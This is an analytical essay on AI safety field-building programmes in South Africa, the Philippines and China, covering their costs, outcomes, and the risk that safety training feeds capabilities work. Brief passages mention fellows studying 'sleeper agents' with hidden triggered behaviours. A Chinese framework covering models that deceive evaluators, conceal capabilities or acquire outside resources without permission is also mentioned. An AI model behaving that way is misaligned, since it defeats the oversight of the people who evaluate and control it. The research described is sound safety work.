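| Lack of contacts | 11 | 9 |
| Unclear career path | 11 | 8 |
| Lack of funding | 5 | 10 |

The camp seems to have made people feel less ignorant, which a week of teaching can do. The changes in contacts and career paths are too small to mean much. The number worried about funding doubled, but this could also be chance. Suppose five people became worried and nobody stopped worrying. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about one time in 16. If some people stopped worrying, the evidence is even weaker.

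There is still good reason to believe the increase. Before the camp, a student who knows little about AI safety does not know how the field pays people. After a week with people who work in it, she knows that a few foreign donors provide most of the money and that the fellowships are competitive. Her new worry is justified, and she is better off learning this before she gives up another career.

### The failures Condor planned for

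In its proposal for South Africa, Condor named five ways the camp could fail and a response to each:

- **Students find the ideas too weird.** Present them scientifically, involve respected organisations and encourage criticism.
- **The camp misses the most talented students.** Recruit at top universities and design a rigorous selection process.
- **Students become interested but do nothing.** Offer grants after the camp and have AI Safety Cape Town take them in.
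- **The format doesn't suit South Africa.** Involve local advisers and organisers.
- **The camp makes no difference.** Choose students who are new to AI safety.

Condor called these some of the most important failure modes and offered to discuss others. In all five, the worst outcome is a wasted week. The list omits two of the three harms that worry field-builders, faster capabilities work and worse public debate, and only partly covers the third, loss of credibility. Condor listed the risk that students would reject strange ideas, but not the risk that they would leave with a bad impression and make things harder for the next group.

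The omissions are mostly reasonable for the camp itself, since a private event for 24 students will hardly affect public debate or the pace of AI. The concern about capabilities applies more to another Condor project, a ten-day bootcamp in Brazil run with the training organisation ML4Good. *Applications are open for ML4Good Brasil July 2024* advertised the bootcamp as a way to "fast-track your deep learning skills" (deep learning is the technique behind most modern AI), and any AI company would value those skills. Condor's results don't include the number of alumni who took AI jobs outside safety, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

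The risk to credibility is greater after the camp than during it. The new groups at Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch may be professors' first contact with AI safety there, and some of the founders may have had little more than a week of training. Araujo's essay warned about this kind of first contact. Nothing suggests that it went badly at either university, and AI Safety Cape Town could give the founders advice that most new groups lack. But Condor counted the two groups as a success as soon as they existed, before their effect on either university was known.

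Condor may also have dropped one of its own remedies, grants to participants after the camp. It had budgeted $8,000 for them, or about $360 each, but the final list of spending does not include them. Condor may have paid the grants from another budget. If it did not, participants went without its main financial help, and twice as many of them worried about money after the camp as before.

### Few jobs at home

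A camp that goes well can also harm a student. The organisers tell her that she is exceptionally talented and that AI safety urgently needs people like her. She spends a year on courses and applications, perhaps turning down a good job, and then finds almost no work in the field in her own country.

Jobs in AI safety are scarce everywhere, but a graduate in London can apply to several local employers. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* found no university laboratory in the region devoted to technical alignment. The strongest community is in Buenos Aires, where a group with a couple of hundred members runs weekly workshops and a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Its members have published research on supervising AI systems, but mostly through weekend hackathons and volunteer work, because no permanent institution employs them. The survey concludes that the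 region's training programmes still mostly send people abroad. One reader, who had studied the options for young people in Chile, agreed that most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union.

Moving abroad for a job usually requires a visa. A Brazilian or South African who is as good as a British applicant may still lose a job in London because the employer can't or won't sponsor her. Remote work avoids this, but the employer must be willing to hire a junior researcher it will rarely meet. Condor did not report visas among the barriers participants named, and its accounts mention them only as a minor expense of running the camp. It is therefore unknown how often visas stop trainees from poorer countries, though it would be easy to ask them.

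The harm seems limited, because Condor's students came from some of the best universities in their countries and had other options. A week away is a small disruption, and many employers value machine-learning skills. Some field-builders may worry, however, that the job a student falls back on could well be capabilities work. Governance students have less to fall back on, since few local employers need someone who has specialised in catastrophic risks from AI.

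An organiser can reduce the harm with little effort by telling applicants, before they accept a place, how many former participants found paid safety work and how many applied without success. Condor's figures would have been discouraging. In Brazil about two of 45 people had reached what it called a position, and in South Africa two of eight applicants had got past the early stages.

### After the camp

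Condor Camp ended too soon to tell what became of most of its students. The survey of Latin America that reported its end gives no date or reason, but suggests more generally that the region's field was too small to sustain such programmes. The team was small, and one organiser had left before the South African camp, so the local partners took on more of the work.

A lack of funding is another plausible but unconfirmed explanation for Condor's end. Condor had raised very little on Manifund. Arkose had received similar ratings from its participants, yet it closed in 2025 after asking every major funder of AI safety field-building for support.

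South African students could still get some of what Condor had offered. Condor's partner, now called AI Safety South Africa, later helped run a research fellowship in Cape Town, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Residential training also returned under another organiser. *ML4Good Spring 2026 Bootcamps Applications Open* lists South Africa among the locations for an eight-day, fully funded camp with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy.

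## The Philippines: when safety training may feed capabilities work

A technical bootcamp teaches skills that AI companies also pay for. WhiteBox Research, a non-profit that three people founded in Manila in August 2023, aimed to teach these skills in depth to people who were mostly new to AI safety. Before the training began, both WhiteBox and Araujo, its first large donor, wrote about the risk that it would help capabilities work.

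### What WhiteBox taught

The subject was mechanistic interpretability. A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that uses millions or billions of numbers. A training process adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. The developers can then read every number, but they don't know what any of them is for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers do. For example, they might guess that one small part of the model handles grammar, switch it off, and see whether the model's grammar gets worse.

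The fellows tried this at a two-day hackathon. The winning team repeated a project that had found a neuron (a single unit of the network) that helps GPT-2, a small, old language model, predict the word "an". They then used the same method to look for the parts that predict "has" or "have". Safety researchers hope to use more advanced versions of these methods to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. WhiteBox also liked the subject because beginners get quick feedback on their ideas.

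WhiteBox Research received 53 applications for its first fellowship, in 2024, and accepted 13 people aged 18 to 26. Applicants solved visual puzzles, answered essay questions about AI alignment, took a coding test that was tricky even with GPT-4's help, and had an interview. One of the 13 had won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, and another had raised money for a start-up at 19.

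The fellowship took 10 to 15 hours a week for about five months, including an eight-hour session most Saturdays. Anyone who finished received 10,000 pesos (about $178), which works out at 50 to 75 cents an hour. Ten fellows went on from the training phase to research. Six of them each took a problem from a list of 200 open problems by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Two joined a project at Apart Research, the hackathon organiser, to test whether models could assist catastrophic cyberattacks. The other two studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers a hidden behaviour.

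Fellows also did well in two of Apart's hackathons in May 2024. Four came third in one with a test of whether models refuse to answer dangerous questions. A fifth was on the three-person team that won the other with a project on removing hazardous knowledge from open-source models. That team also included Kyle Reynoso, a WhiteBox staff member, so its win is weaker evidence that the training worked.

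The programme was cheap. WhiteBox had asked for $73,460 and received $61,460 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, and $12,420 through Manifund. In total, that comes to about $7,400 for each fellow who reached the research phase. WhiteBox asked for $136,240 for a second group. According to Tan, who co-founded WhiteBox and ran its operations, the fund gave $93,200 and small donors on Manifund added $2,005.

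### How safety training could supply AI companies

The fear that safety graduates will end up in capabilities work is especially relevant to a course like this one. To study how a model works, fellows have to learn to program one, run experiments on it and debug their code, which is also much of an AI engineer's job. The arguments for safety may also draw in able people who had planned a career outside AI, and an ordinary AI job pays better than another fellowship.

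In his 2023 essay, Araujo mentions people he had recently met from low- and middle-income countries who found the arguments for AI safety convincing and moved abroad for fellowships, but ended up doing capabilities research in labs. These cases made him take more seriously the possibility that field-building as a whole does harm. He also worried about people who were drawn to AI but never cared about safety. At a recent effective altruism conference, he had talked with at least three people who wanted to work on "AI apps".

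Araujo does not say how many people moved into capabilities research or who employed them. He admits that the line between safety and capabilities is often unclear, so some of them may have thought of their work as safety.

More importantly, he does not discuss what they would have done without the fellowships. Suppose a programme trains ten people, and three go into safety and seven into the AI industry. If seven of the ten would have gone into the industry anyway, the programme has added three people to safety and none to the industry. If only four would have, it has added three to each. Even the second result could be good overall, because the safety field is so small.

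WhiteBox's first group probably included people of both kinds. The informatics medallist and the start-up founder would have had good prospects in technology anyway. Another fellow, a master's student who had won a gold medal for chemistry research at school, may not have been thinking about AI. WhiteBox did not publish the careers its fellows had planned, but it did ask about their interest in becoming safety or interpretability researchers. The average answer rose during the training from "neutral" to "interested", which meant that this was one of their top three career plans, alongside two others.

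Jobs in interpretability itself are often at companies that build AI. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers at universities and non-profits. Sharkey advised WhiteBox. Nanda, whose list of problems the fellows used, works at Google DeepMind. A fellow who became very good at interpretability might therefore apply to a company with large safety and capabilities teams.

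The research can also help capabilities directly. Someone who discovers why a model makes a mistake may be able to correct it, which would make the model more useful to its owner. Goodfire (2025), an interpretability company in San Francisco, advertised its fellowship by calling such research essential to "building aligned, powerful AI models". The beginners in Manila were unlikely to make such a discovery, and WhiteBox did not expect immediately useful research from them, so the jobs they took later are a more serious concern.

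### WhiteBox's precautions

WhiteBox Research's 2023 proposal includes a premortem, in which the planners imagine that their project has failed and ask why. One possible failure was that the fellows or their research would help capabilities significantly more than safety. WhiteBox thought this risk was small. It expected that people suited to safety research would eventually be persuaded by the arguments, and that open discussion would work better than pressure to believe them.

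WhiteBox also ruled out helping anyone to get a non-safety job at a top AI lab or to do explicit capabilities research. It would have a policy on hazardous information (findings that could do harm if they spread) and would remove people who repeatedly broke the policy.

The people in the cases Araujo described already believed the arguments, so persuasion would not have prevented those cases. Someone can think that AI is dangerous and still join a lab because it pays enough to support her family or because she hopes to make it more careful.

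The rule about jobs is sensible but weak. WhiteBox could refuse to write a reference, but a fellow could still put a hackathon prize and published code on her CV. The rule also allows safety jobs at the same labs, and someone who takes one can later move to a capabilities team. WhiteBox could hardly forbid those jobs, since they are among the best in the field. The rule may have been most useful for telling applicants what the programme was for. WhiteBox's 2024 premortem repeats the rule but no longer mentions hazardous information.

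Careful selection might do more than either rule. WhiteBox intended to select for motivation first and ability second, yet its average fellow began the course neutral about a career in safety. *Simon Lermen's Shortform* criticises MATS, a much larger research fellowship, for paying too little attention to what applicants understand about AI safety. Lermen's intuition is that someone who understands AI safety well but has no technical skill is more valuable to the field than a skilled person who doesn't understand it. This goes too far for an interpretability course, whose graduates have to be able to program, but a course could require both skill and understanding.

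Another way to avoid the problem is to recruit people who already have the skills. *Arkose is closing* describes calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Arkose could hardly increase the supply of AI engineers, because its clients were already AI engineers, so anyone it moved into safety was a gain. WhiteBox could not have done this without giving up the students it most wanted to find.

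### Was AI already too mainstream for this to matter?

Araujo gave WhiteBox Research $12,000 later in 2023, from a budget Manifund let him distribute. In a comment on its proposal, he called mechanistic interpretability "quite dual-use" and worried that the first such programme in the region might create excitement about capabilities instead of safety. He went ahead because the founders knew about the danger and because he thought AI was already mainstream enough that the programme would make little difference.

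He was surely right about excitement. Filipinos' interest in AI did not depend on a class of 13. In *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable* (2024), the government technology institute DOST-ASTI called the country a global leader in the use of generative AI by knowledge workers. Some of the applicants WhiteBox rejected already had more background in machine learning than those it accepted. Reynoso, who taught on the fellowship, had a day job as a machine-learning engineer for an Australian start-up.

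But Araujo's argument is weaker for skills than for excitement, because people can use a chatbot without knowing how to train one. Even so, five months of part-time study probably did not prepare the fellows to work at a leading lab. The few who went on to serious research training might have been qualified, and their effect on capabilities work depends on whether the lab would have found someone equally good elsewhere.

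One more good applicant from Manila would probably make little difference to the leading AI labs. MATS alone received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and made about 120 offers, and the labs can recruit from a much larger group than that. This weakens the concern that the programme helps capabilities work, but safety employers also turn away many applicants, so the same reasoning reduces the programme's expected benefit. A supporter of WhiteBox has to believe that good safety researchers are harder to replace than good AI engineers. That may be true of exceptional people, but nothing published about the fellows can confirm it.

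Some people have also moved in the opposite direction. Reynoso says that working for WhiteBox led him to spend considerable time on technical safety research he would not otherwise have done. WhiteBox Research's *Reflections on AI safety and governance research* announced a talk by a researcher who had spent a year making language model training more efficient and now helps write safety standards to support the European Union's AI Act. Neither case resulted from the fellowship, since Reynoso was an employee and the speaker was a guest. The two cases show that people with a technical background can move into safety work as well as out of it, but a few anecdotes in either direction cannot establish which is more common.

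### Manila or Berkeley

Even if WhiteBox did no harm, its donors might have achieved more by spending the money in an established centre. Gaurav Yadav, a community builder who commented on WhiteBox's proposal, thought a new centre might be useful but wondered whether people who wanted to work on alignment would gain more from visiting Berkeley. He also doubted that one team member with formal interpretability experience could teach 10 to 15 people. Araujo too expected mentorship to be the main difficulty, and wondered whether investing in talent near existing centres would be more cost-effective.

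Large programmes in those centres can offer far more supervision. MATS's summer 2025 fellowship had 57 mentors for 98 fellows. WhiteBox found three outside mentors for its ten researchers, after asking for volunteers to spend about 45 minutes a week with one or two fellows over video. Fellows in Berkeley also meet possible employers, whom fellows in Manila may know only by email. And since MATS turns away many applicants, a donor could pay for more places there, if the number is limited by money rather than mentors.

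WhiteBox replied that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia could not easily visit or move to Berkeley. Its costs were also low. A furnished one-bedroom flat in Manila rented for $250 to $400 a month, and the 2023 budget, including running costs, came to about $4,300 for each month of full-time staff work. If a training place in Berkeley cost five times as much, it would have to be five times as likely to produce a safety researcher to be equally good value. WhiteBox hoped that low rents and relaxed visa rules would attract foreign researchers too.

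Araujo also mentioned visas, but relied more on the value of information. The field had tried so few programmes outside its main centres that he thought one more was worth funding for what the field could learn from it, even if it might fail. Condor Camp had made him more hopeful about this kind of search. His argument was reasonable for a grant of $12,000, but the information is valuable only if somebody later records what became of the fellows and other funders can use that record.

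Donors may not face as sharp a choice between the two places as this debate suggests. WhiteBox hoped that its best fellows would win places at MATS, so it would have prepared people for the established centres rather than competed with them. But going abroad could also lead fellows into capabilities research. In the cases that worried Araujo, people left their countries for safety fellowships before they made that move, and Berkeley is close to many of the companies that might hire them. A fellow who stayed in Manila would be further from those jobs, but also from most jobs in safety.

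Some people in Manila work in the field without moving abroad permanently. A researcher who writes as lenz lists work for an AI policy group, the Asia Foundation and an MIT project, among others, and helped run Condor Camp's first Southeast Asian camp, in Singapore. Such a career depends on a series of small projects and may not suit people who need a steady income.

### What became of the fellows

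In mid-2024 WhiteBox Research published forecasts for its first group, averaging the estimates of its three staff members. These were its goals for the rest of the year, with the progress it had reported by July:

| Goal | Forecast | Progress by July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows solve, or make substantial progress on, at least four of Nanda's problems by the end of September | 54% | Six fellows were each working on one |
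| At least one fellow wins a half-time or larger safety fellowship, job or grant because of WhiteBox | 75% | Apart had invited five fellows to its research programme |
| At least four fellows spend ten hours a week on safety study or projects at the end of the year | 79% | Ten fellows were in the research phase |

The first forecast was fairly ambitious. If the six fellows had equal and independent chances of success, each would need about a 60% chance for there to be a 54% chance that at least four succeed. The second forecast was 52% until Apart sent its invitations.

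WhiteBox's public reports on Manifund do not include the results. In them, Tan accounts for the money and refers readers to a separate retrospective on the first group. The forecasts also assumed full funding for the second group, but the $93,200 that WhiteBox received covered only its cheaper plan, so they may not have applied. The invitations from Apart make the second goal the most likely of the three to have been met, but the people invited did not necessarily go on to work half-time, and Apart might have invited them without WhiteBox.

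None of the three forecasts was about capabilities work. WhiteBox could have asked how many fellows would be working on AI outside safety after a year, and how many of those had planned to do so before they applied. With 13 people, this would have taken an afternoon and tested whether the worst failure in its premortem had happened.

WhiteBox has probably stopped running programmes. Its second group was under way when Tan wrote his final reports, and it had hoped to open a third to the whole of Southeast Asia in June 2025. Tan now helps organisations find candidates at 80,000 Hours, and he describes WhiteBox's aims in the past tense. WhiteBox still has a donation page written in the present tense, but the page is undated.

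The larger programmes publish more about their alumni, but not enough to settle the question either. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, perhaps from a little over a quarter of the 446 researchers that Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says it has supported. According to the survey summary, the share working at AI safety organisations, including companies, was between 50% and more than 80%, depending on the cohort. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to reply.

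The survey does not show how many alumni do capabilities work. MATS reports separate figures for people at safety organisations and at frontier labs, but these overlap too much to represent separate groups, and labs employ both safety and capabilities researchers. Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers raises the same difficulty. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) relays the company's statement that it hired 40% of the first group full time. That is an impressive result for the fellows' careers, but whether it is a gain for safety depends on what each of them does at Anthropic.

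In the MATS survey, alumni most often said they had gained better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30), followed by professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Skills and a good CV are just as useful in applying for a capabilities job. Connections and references may do more to keep people in safety because they come from people who work in it, but a small programme in Manila would find these hardest to provide.

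### Governance projects at Diliman

A newer group in Metro Manila, AI Safety Diliman, does work that carries much less of this risk. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) previewed an event on 24 May where the first participants in the group's governance programme were to present their research. One project tested whether language models take sides, avoid the subject, or change their answers with the wording and language of the question when asked about the impeachment of Sara Duterte, who became vice-president in 2022.

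Another project used workshops with employees in business process outsourcing (the call-centre and office work that Filipino firms do for foreign clients) to study how AI is changing their tasks, productivity targets and monitoring. It aimed to develop rules that reflect their experience. A legal project examined how countries that mostly use advanced AI systems made elsewhere could turn broad safety principles into enforceable law, including for risks that cross borders.

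These projects use local knowledge that a researcher in London or Berkeley would struggle to acquire, and they teach very little that would help a company build a more powerful model. Only the legal project comes close to addressing the catastrophic risks that WhiteBox's founders had in mind. The field-builders at Kairos still supported the event, as did the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

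## China: safety work in a country that builds frontier models

China has several companies that compete with the leading AI developers. DeepSeek's R1 model shook global financial markets in January 2025. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, now have a Chinese model as their base. A small safety programme in Brazil or the Philippines could hardly change the pace of AI, because neither country has such a company, but one in China might. A trainee there who lost interest in safety could join a major developer without leaving the country, and an official who came to believe in powerful AI would have Chinese companies to fund.

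China is still an upper-middle-income country by the World Bank's measure. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six countries that rose to a higher income group in July 2026, and China is not among them. UDLAP's *Mapped* also places China in the upper-middle-income group, along with Brazil. In the late 2010s, China had plenty of AI engineers, but only a small group of scientists worried about catastrophic risks, and very few organisations were devoted to them.

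### The case for waiting

The best-known argument for restraint in China is Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had lived in China for almost a year and spent the previous year researching how effective altruism might develop there. He was writing about the whole movement rather than AI safety in particular, but translating its ideas would also mean choosing Chinese words for catastrophic risk.

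The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, had three problems. Its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the phrase sounded obviously foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One proposed translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from the Chinese title of a video game about zombies.

A badly translated name for a movement can stick, as 80,000 Hours' early message about earning to give did. Todd thought this risk was especially high in China because of censorship. If the authorities object to the movement under that name, a better translation may come too late to help.

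Translating a book can also preserve ideas its author has given up. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to effective altruism, was the obvious book to translate, but Todd thought it said too much about donating to charity and global health, and too little about careers, policy and global catastrophes. English-speaking readers already had the wrong impression of effective altruism, but Chinese readers could still get a more accurate one.

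Todd proposed that organisers start by talking to friends, to existing members of the movement who spoke the language, and to people those members knew. They might then hold small lectures for promising groups. They would begin to write only once the community had around 100 people. They would test each text on people they knew before publishing it, and publish books and podcasts before short articles. The writers should produce new material instead of translating. For example, they might quote Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of about 400 BC who urged universal concern for others, rather than the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Todd would have waited longest before starting in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

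This applies the fidelity model to a foreign language, and several readers thought it went too far. David Moss replied that most of the arguments were against mass publicity, not translation. A group of ten people can read a translated essay without publicizing it, he argued, and without a translation they may struggle through the English or read nothing. Todd answered that people who translate material usually want to share it widely.

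A founder of the Czech effective altruism group thought Todd underestimated the downsides of waiting. The founder argued that people who could start groups have other careers open and may lose interest, and that they find it hard to build the connections Todd wanted them to have first. On an academic salary alone, the Czech founder would have had to spend more than a month's disposable income to attend a conference in Oxford. Todd pointed out that the Czech organisers already had good contacts abroad, and asked how accurately the press had described them and whether they had put off anyone important. The founder said the coverage was reasonable with one exception, but did not want to discuss the second question publicly.

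Experience in Germany supported Todd's view more clearly. A member of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked there and in Switzerland, said early mistakes had been hard to correct. Journalists kept asking about donations, and many articles quoted Singer's views on infanticide.

The most important reply for China came from a Chinese national living in the West, who broadly agreed with Todd but saw a problem with private outreach because the Chinese government closely watches recruitment by foreign movements. About ten years earlier, the commenter's missionary friends had described police who monitored their meetings, kept them below 20 people and sometimes harassed them. The commenter did not know whether this still happened or would apply to effective altruism. If it did, private outreach, which Todd considered safest, would be the method most likely to worry the police, since they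 can at least inspect a translated book.

Another reader suggested a trial in Taiwan. This makes sense linguistically, but Beijing claims the island, so arriving from Taipei could harm a foreign movement's prospects in mainland China more than an awkward name would.

Todd later wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures. Even for China, he had wanted people to start by building a capable native-language team and then invest heavily in it, and he praised the Tianxia Fellowship there as an example.

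### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded, has done the most of any organisation to connect Chinese and foreign AI safety work. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, describes Concordia as a Beijing-based social enterprise and Tse as a former J.P. Morgan investment banker. He had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the University of Hong Kong and Harvard. He therefore had much of the background Todd wanted in a founder.

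Some of Tse's early work was translation. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and advised several authors on publishing their works on AI in China. Translating the charter was much less risky than the mass outreach Todd had warned about, because it is a short text for readers who already follow AI. A poor phrase in it would probably only have annoyed some specialists.

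Concordia also worked on international dialogue. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager there, handled its engagement with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and "Track II" dialogues (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*). Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings where experts whose governments listen to them can explore ideas without committing anyone to them. Ng was also a writer for an international scientific report on AI safety, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her as a contributor. She can bring Chinese views into such a report during drafting.

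Concordia's best-known publications explain China to foreigners. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups had written a substantial portion of them. Topics included making a language model forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" by models. Concordia judged that the relevance and quality of this research had increased substantially. The monthly figure is an average for one period, so it doesn't show how fast research was growing, and it depends on which papers Concordia considered relevant to frontier safety.

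Concordia AI's English-language newsletter had over 1,000 subscribers when *AI Safety in China #19* came out in April 2025. Its archive shows that it had reached issue 31 by October 2026 and was appearing about every two weeks. The newsletter gives Western organisations a place to find out what a Chinese standards committee has decided, which they hardly had in 2018.

Concordia has since moved closer to the laboratories. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. It also runs a platform for testing frontier models and launched the second version on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke at Concordia's forum there, as did the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse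 were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia started with specialists and then expanded its public role, roughly the order Todd recommended.

Concordia accounts for only part of the Chinese field. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. It traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The subject then became more respectable in China because of invitations to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and the inclusion of prominent Chinese figures in a global statement on extinction risk.

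The scientists and their allies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025. It links universities, research centres and bodies under the industry ministry, and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it mainly represented China abroad and, unlike those institutes, did not test models itself. Some of its members do run tests, though the quality is sometimes unclear.

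### Safety in official documents

Chinese official bodies now discuss catastrophic risk much more often. In July 2025 the World AI Conference released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, although Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. Later that year a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control. The think tank ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

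Chinese government bodies became more involved in AI safety in 2026. State media mentioned "loss of control" after a study session of the top leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*, published in February. A new AI safety group at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, held its first meeting on 31 March. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the group's chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". In September the committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers models that deceive evaluators, conceal their capabilities or acquire outside resources without permission.

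Companies have made some changes too. Concordia's headlines from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance.

None of this shows how carefully the companies test their models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. Nine leading Chinese companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026. They published a safety result for 31 of these, and for only nine at or before launch. That is an average of 95 models per company, so many were probably too weak to need a test for catastrophic misuse. More worryingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control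 risks. It gave no comparable American figures, and the Chinese companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis also found that the new framework places no mandatory duties on developers as their models become more capable.

A further problem with counting official statements is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Officials use it for the security of the political system as well as for the risk that a model might help build a weapon. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, put regime security first among six AI risks in a September 2026 article, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian account of a Newsweek report. A Chinese official who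 calls for AI safety may therefore want a model to refuse questions about the Party, while a researcher in London using the same term might be thinking of questions about viruses.

### Does talk of powerful AI speed up the race?

Araujo feared that officials would respond to a warning about AI by trying to catch up. China is the best place to look for this effect because its government can afford to act on such a warning. The fear depends on the claims that advocates told Chinese leaders something new and that this changed what the government spent. Supporters of international dialogue make a third claim, that the same conversations made agreements easier to reach, and each of the three could be true without the others.

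Advocates can't have been the first to tell China's leaders that AI would be powerful. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Todd's essay came out in 2018, and the Bletchley Park summit took place in 2023.

They probably did tell leaders more about the dangers. Singer and colleagues think a speech by President Xi Jinping suggests that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reports that Party officials have been studying foreign theories of catastrophic risk. This is reasonable evidence that ideas from abroad reached officials, though some Chinese scientists had the same concerns early on. But officials already believed in the rewards of AI, which is the belief they would need to enter a race.

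The claim about spending has the least support. No published study isolates an effect of safety advocacy on China's AI budget, and doing so would be hard because safety activity and AI investment both increased. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and CnAISDA launched the next month. The natural explanation for the investment is DeepSeek's success, since its chief executive soon met the premier and Xi. That success also gave China stronger models to worry about and more reason to take part in international talks, so it could explain much of the safety activity too.

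China's leaders had other reasons to spend. They wanted economic growth, and American export controls had given them a reason to make their own chips. A safety briefing may have persuaded some official to approve a budget, but nobody has produced an example.

A more relevant case came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to slow the pace of frontier AI so that safety work could keep up. According to Vesti.bg, the nationalist Chinese tabloid Global Times saw a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry, because his recommendations would cut China off from advanced American hardware and expertise. China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argues on its podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its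 own progress is the problem. Araujo had predicted this sort of resentment. But the newspapers were defending a policy that China already had, so the episode doesn't show that the warning made anyone speed up.

Safety work in China might even slow the race by persuading US policymakers. In the Time article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Tse disputes the argument that Americans can't risk being careful because China doesn't care about safety. Evidence of Chinese safety research weakens that argument, though Americans who still want to race can cite the 3.6% figure instead.

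The claim about agreements has the best evidence. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these meetings with helping to prepare the government talks on military AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

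The unofficial meetings were clearly not enough to sustain official talks, which stopped for two years after Geneva even though the unofficial meetings continued. A former member of the Biden administration recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave the administration's proposals "a cold shoulder" because of competition and export controls. In this account, China later changed its mind because the world expected the two powers to lead and there was little downside to talking, reasons that don't depend on safety researchers having persuaded anyone.

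Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the Chinese and US governments agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. The US stance had changed after AI became more capable. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* points to Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model it considered dangerously destabilising. China's commercial success probably mattered too. The US treasury secretary said that "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", and China would hardly have counted as one without companies like DeepSeek.

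Dialogue may therefore have helped mainly by preparing people for a decision that their leaders took for other reasons. That preparation is still useful, because officials who have already worked out what they might agree on can move faster once they have permission. The value of the new talks, due to begin in November, is uncertain. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models and follow through. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* is also pessimistic.

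### Who can speak for AI safety in China

An organisation that works between Beijing and Washington has to worry about suspicion from both. Chinese officials may see foreign ideas about AI safety as a way to hold China back, while American officials may suspect that a group allowed to operate in Beijing speaks for the Party. Concordia's status as a social enterprise does not resolve either suspicion, because it does not show who funds the work. Foreign money would be particularly awkward. Todd noted that China had already prohibited foreign non-profits from raising funds there, and a donation from an American foundation could confirm Chinese officials' suspicions. Publishing a list of funders would help reassure readers abroad but might cause trouble in China.

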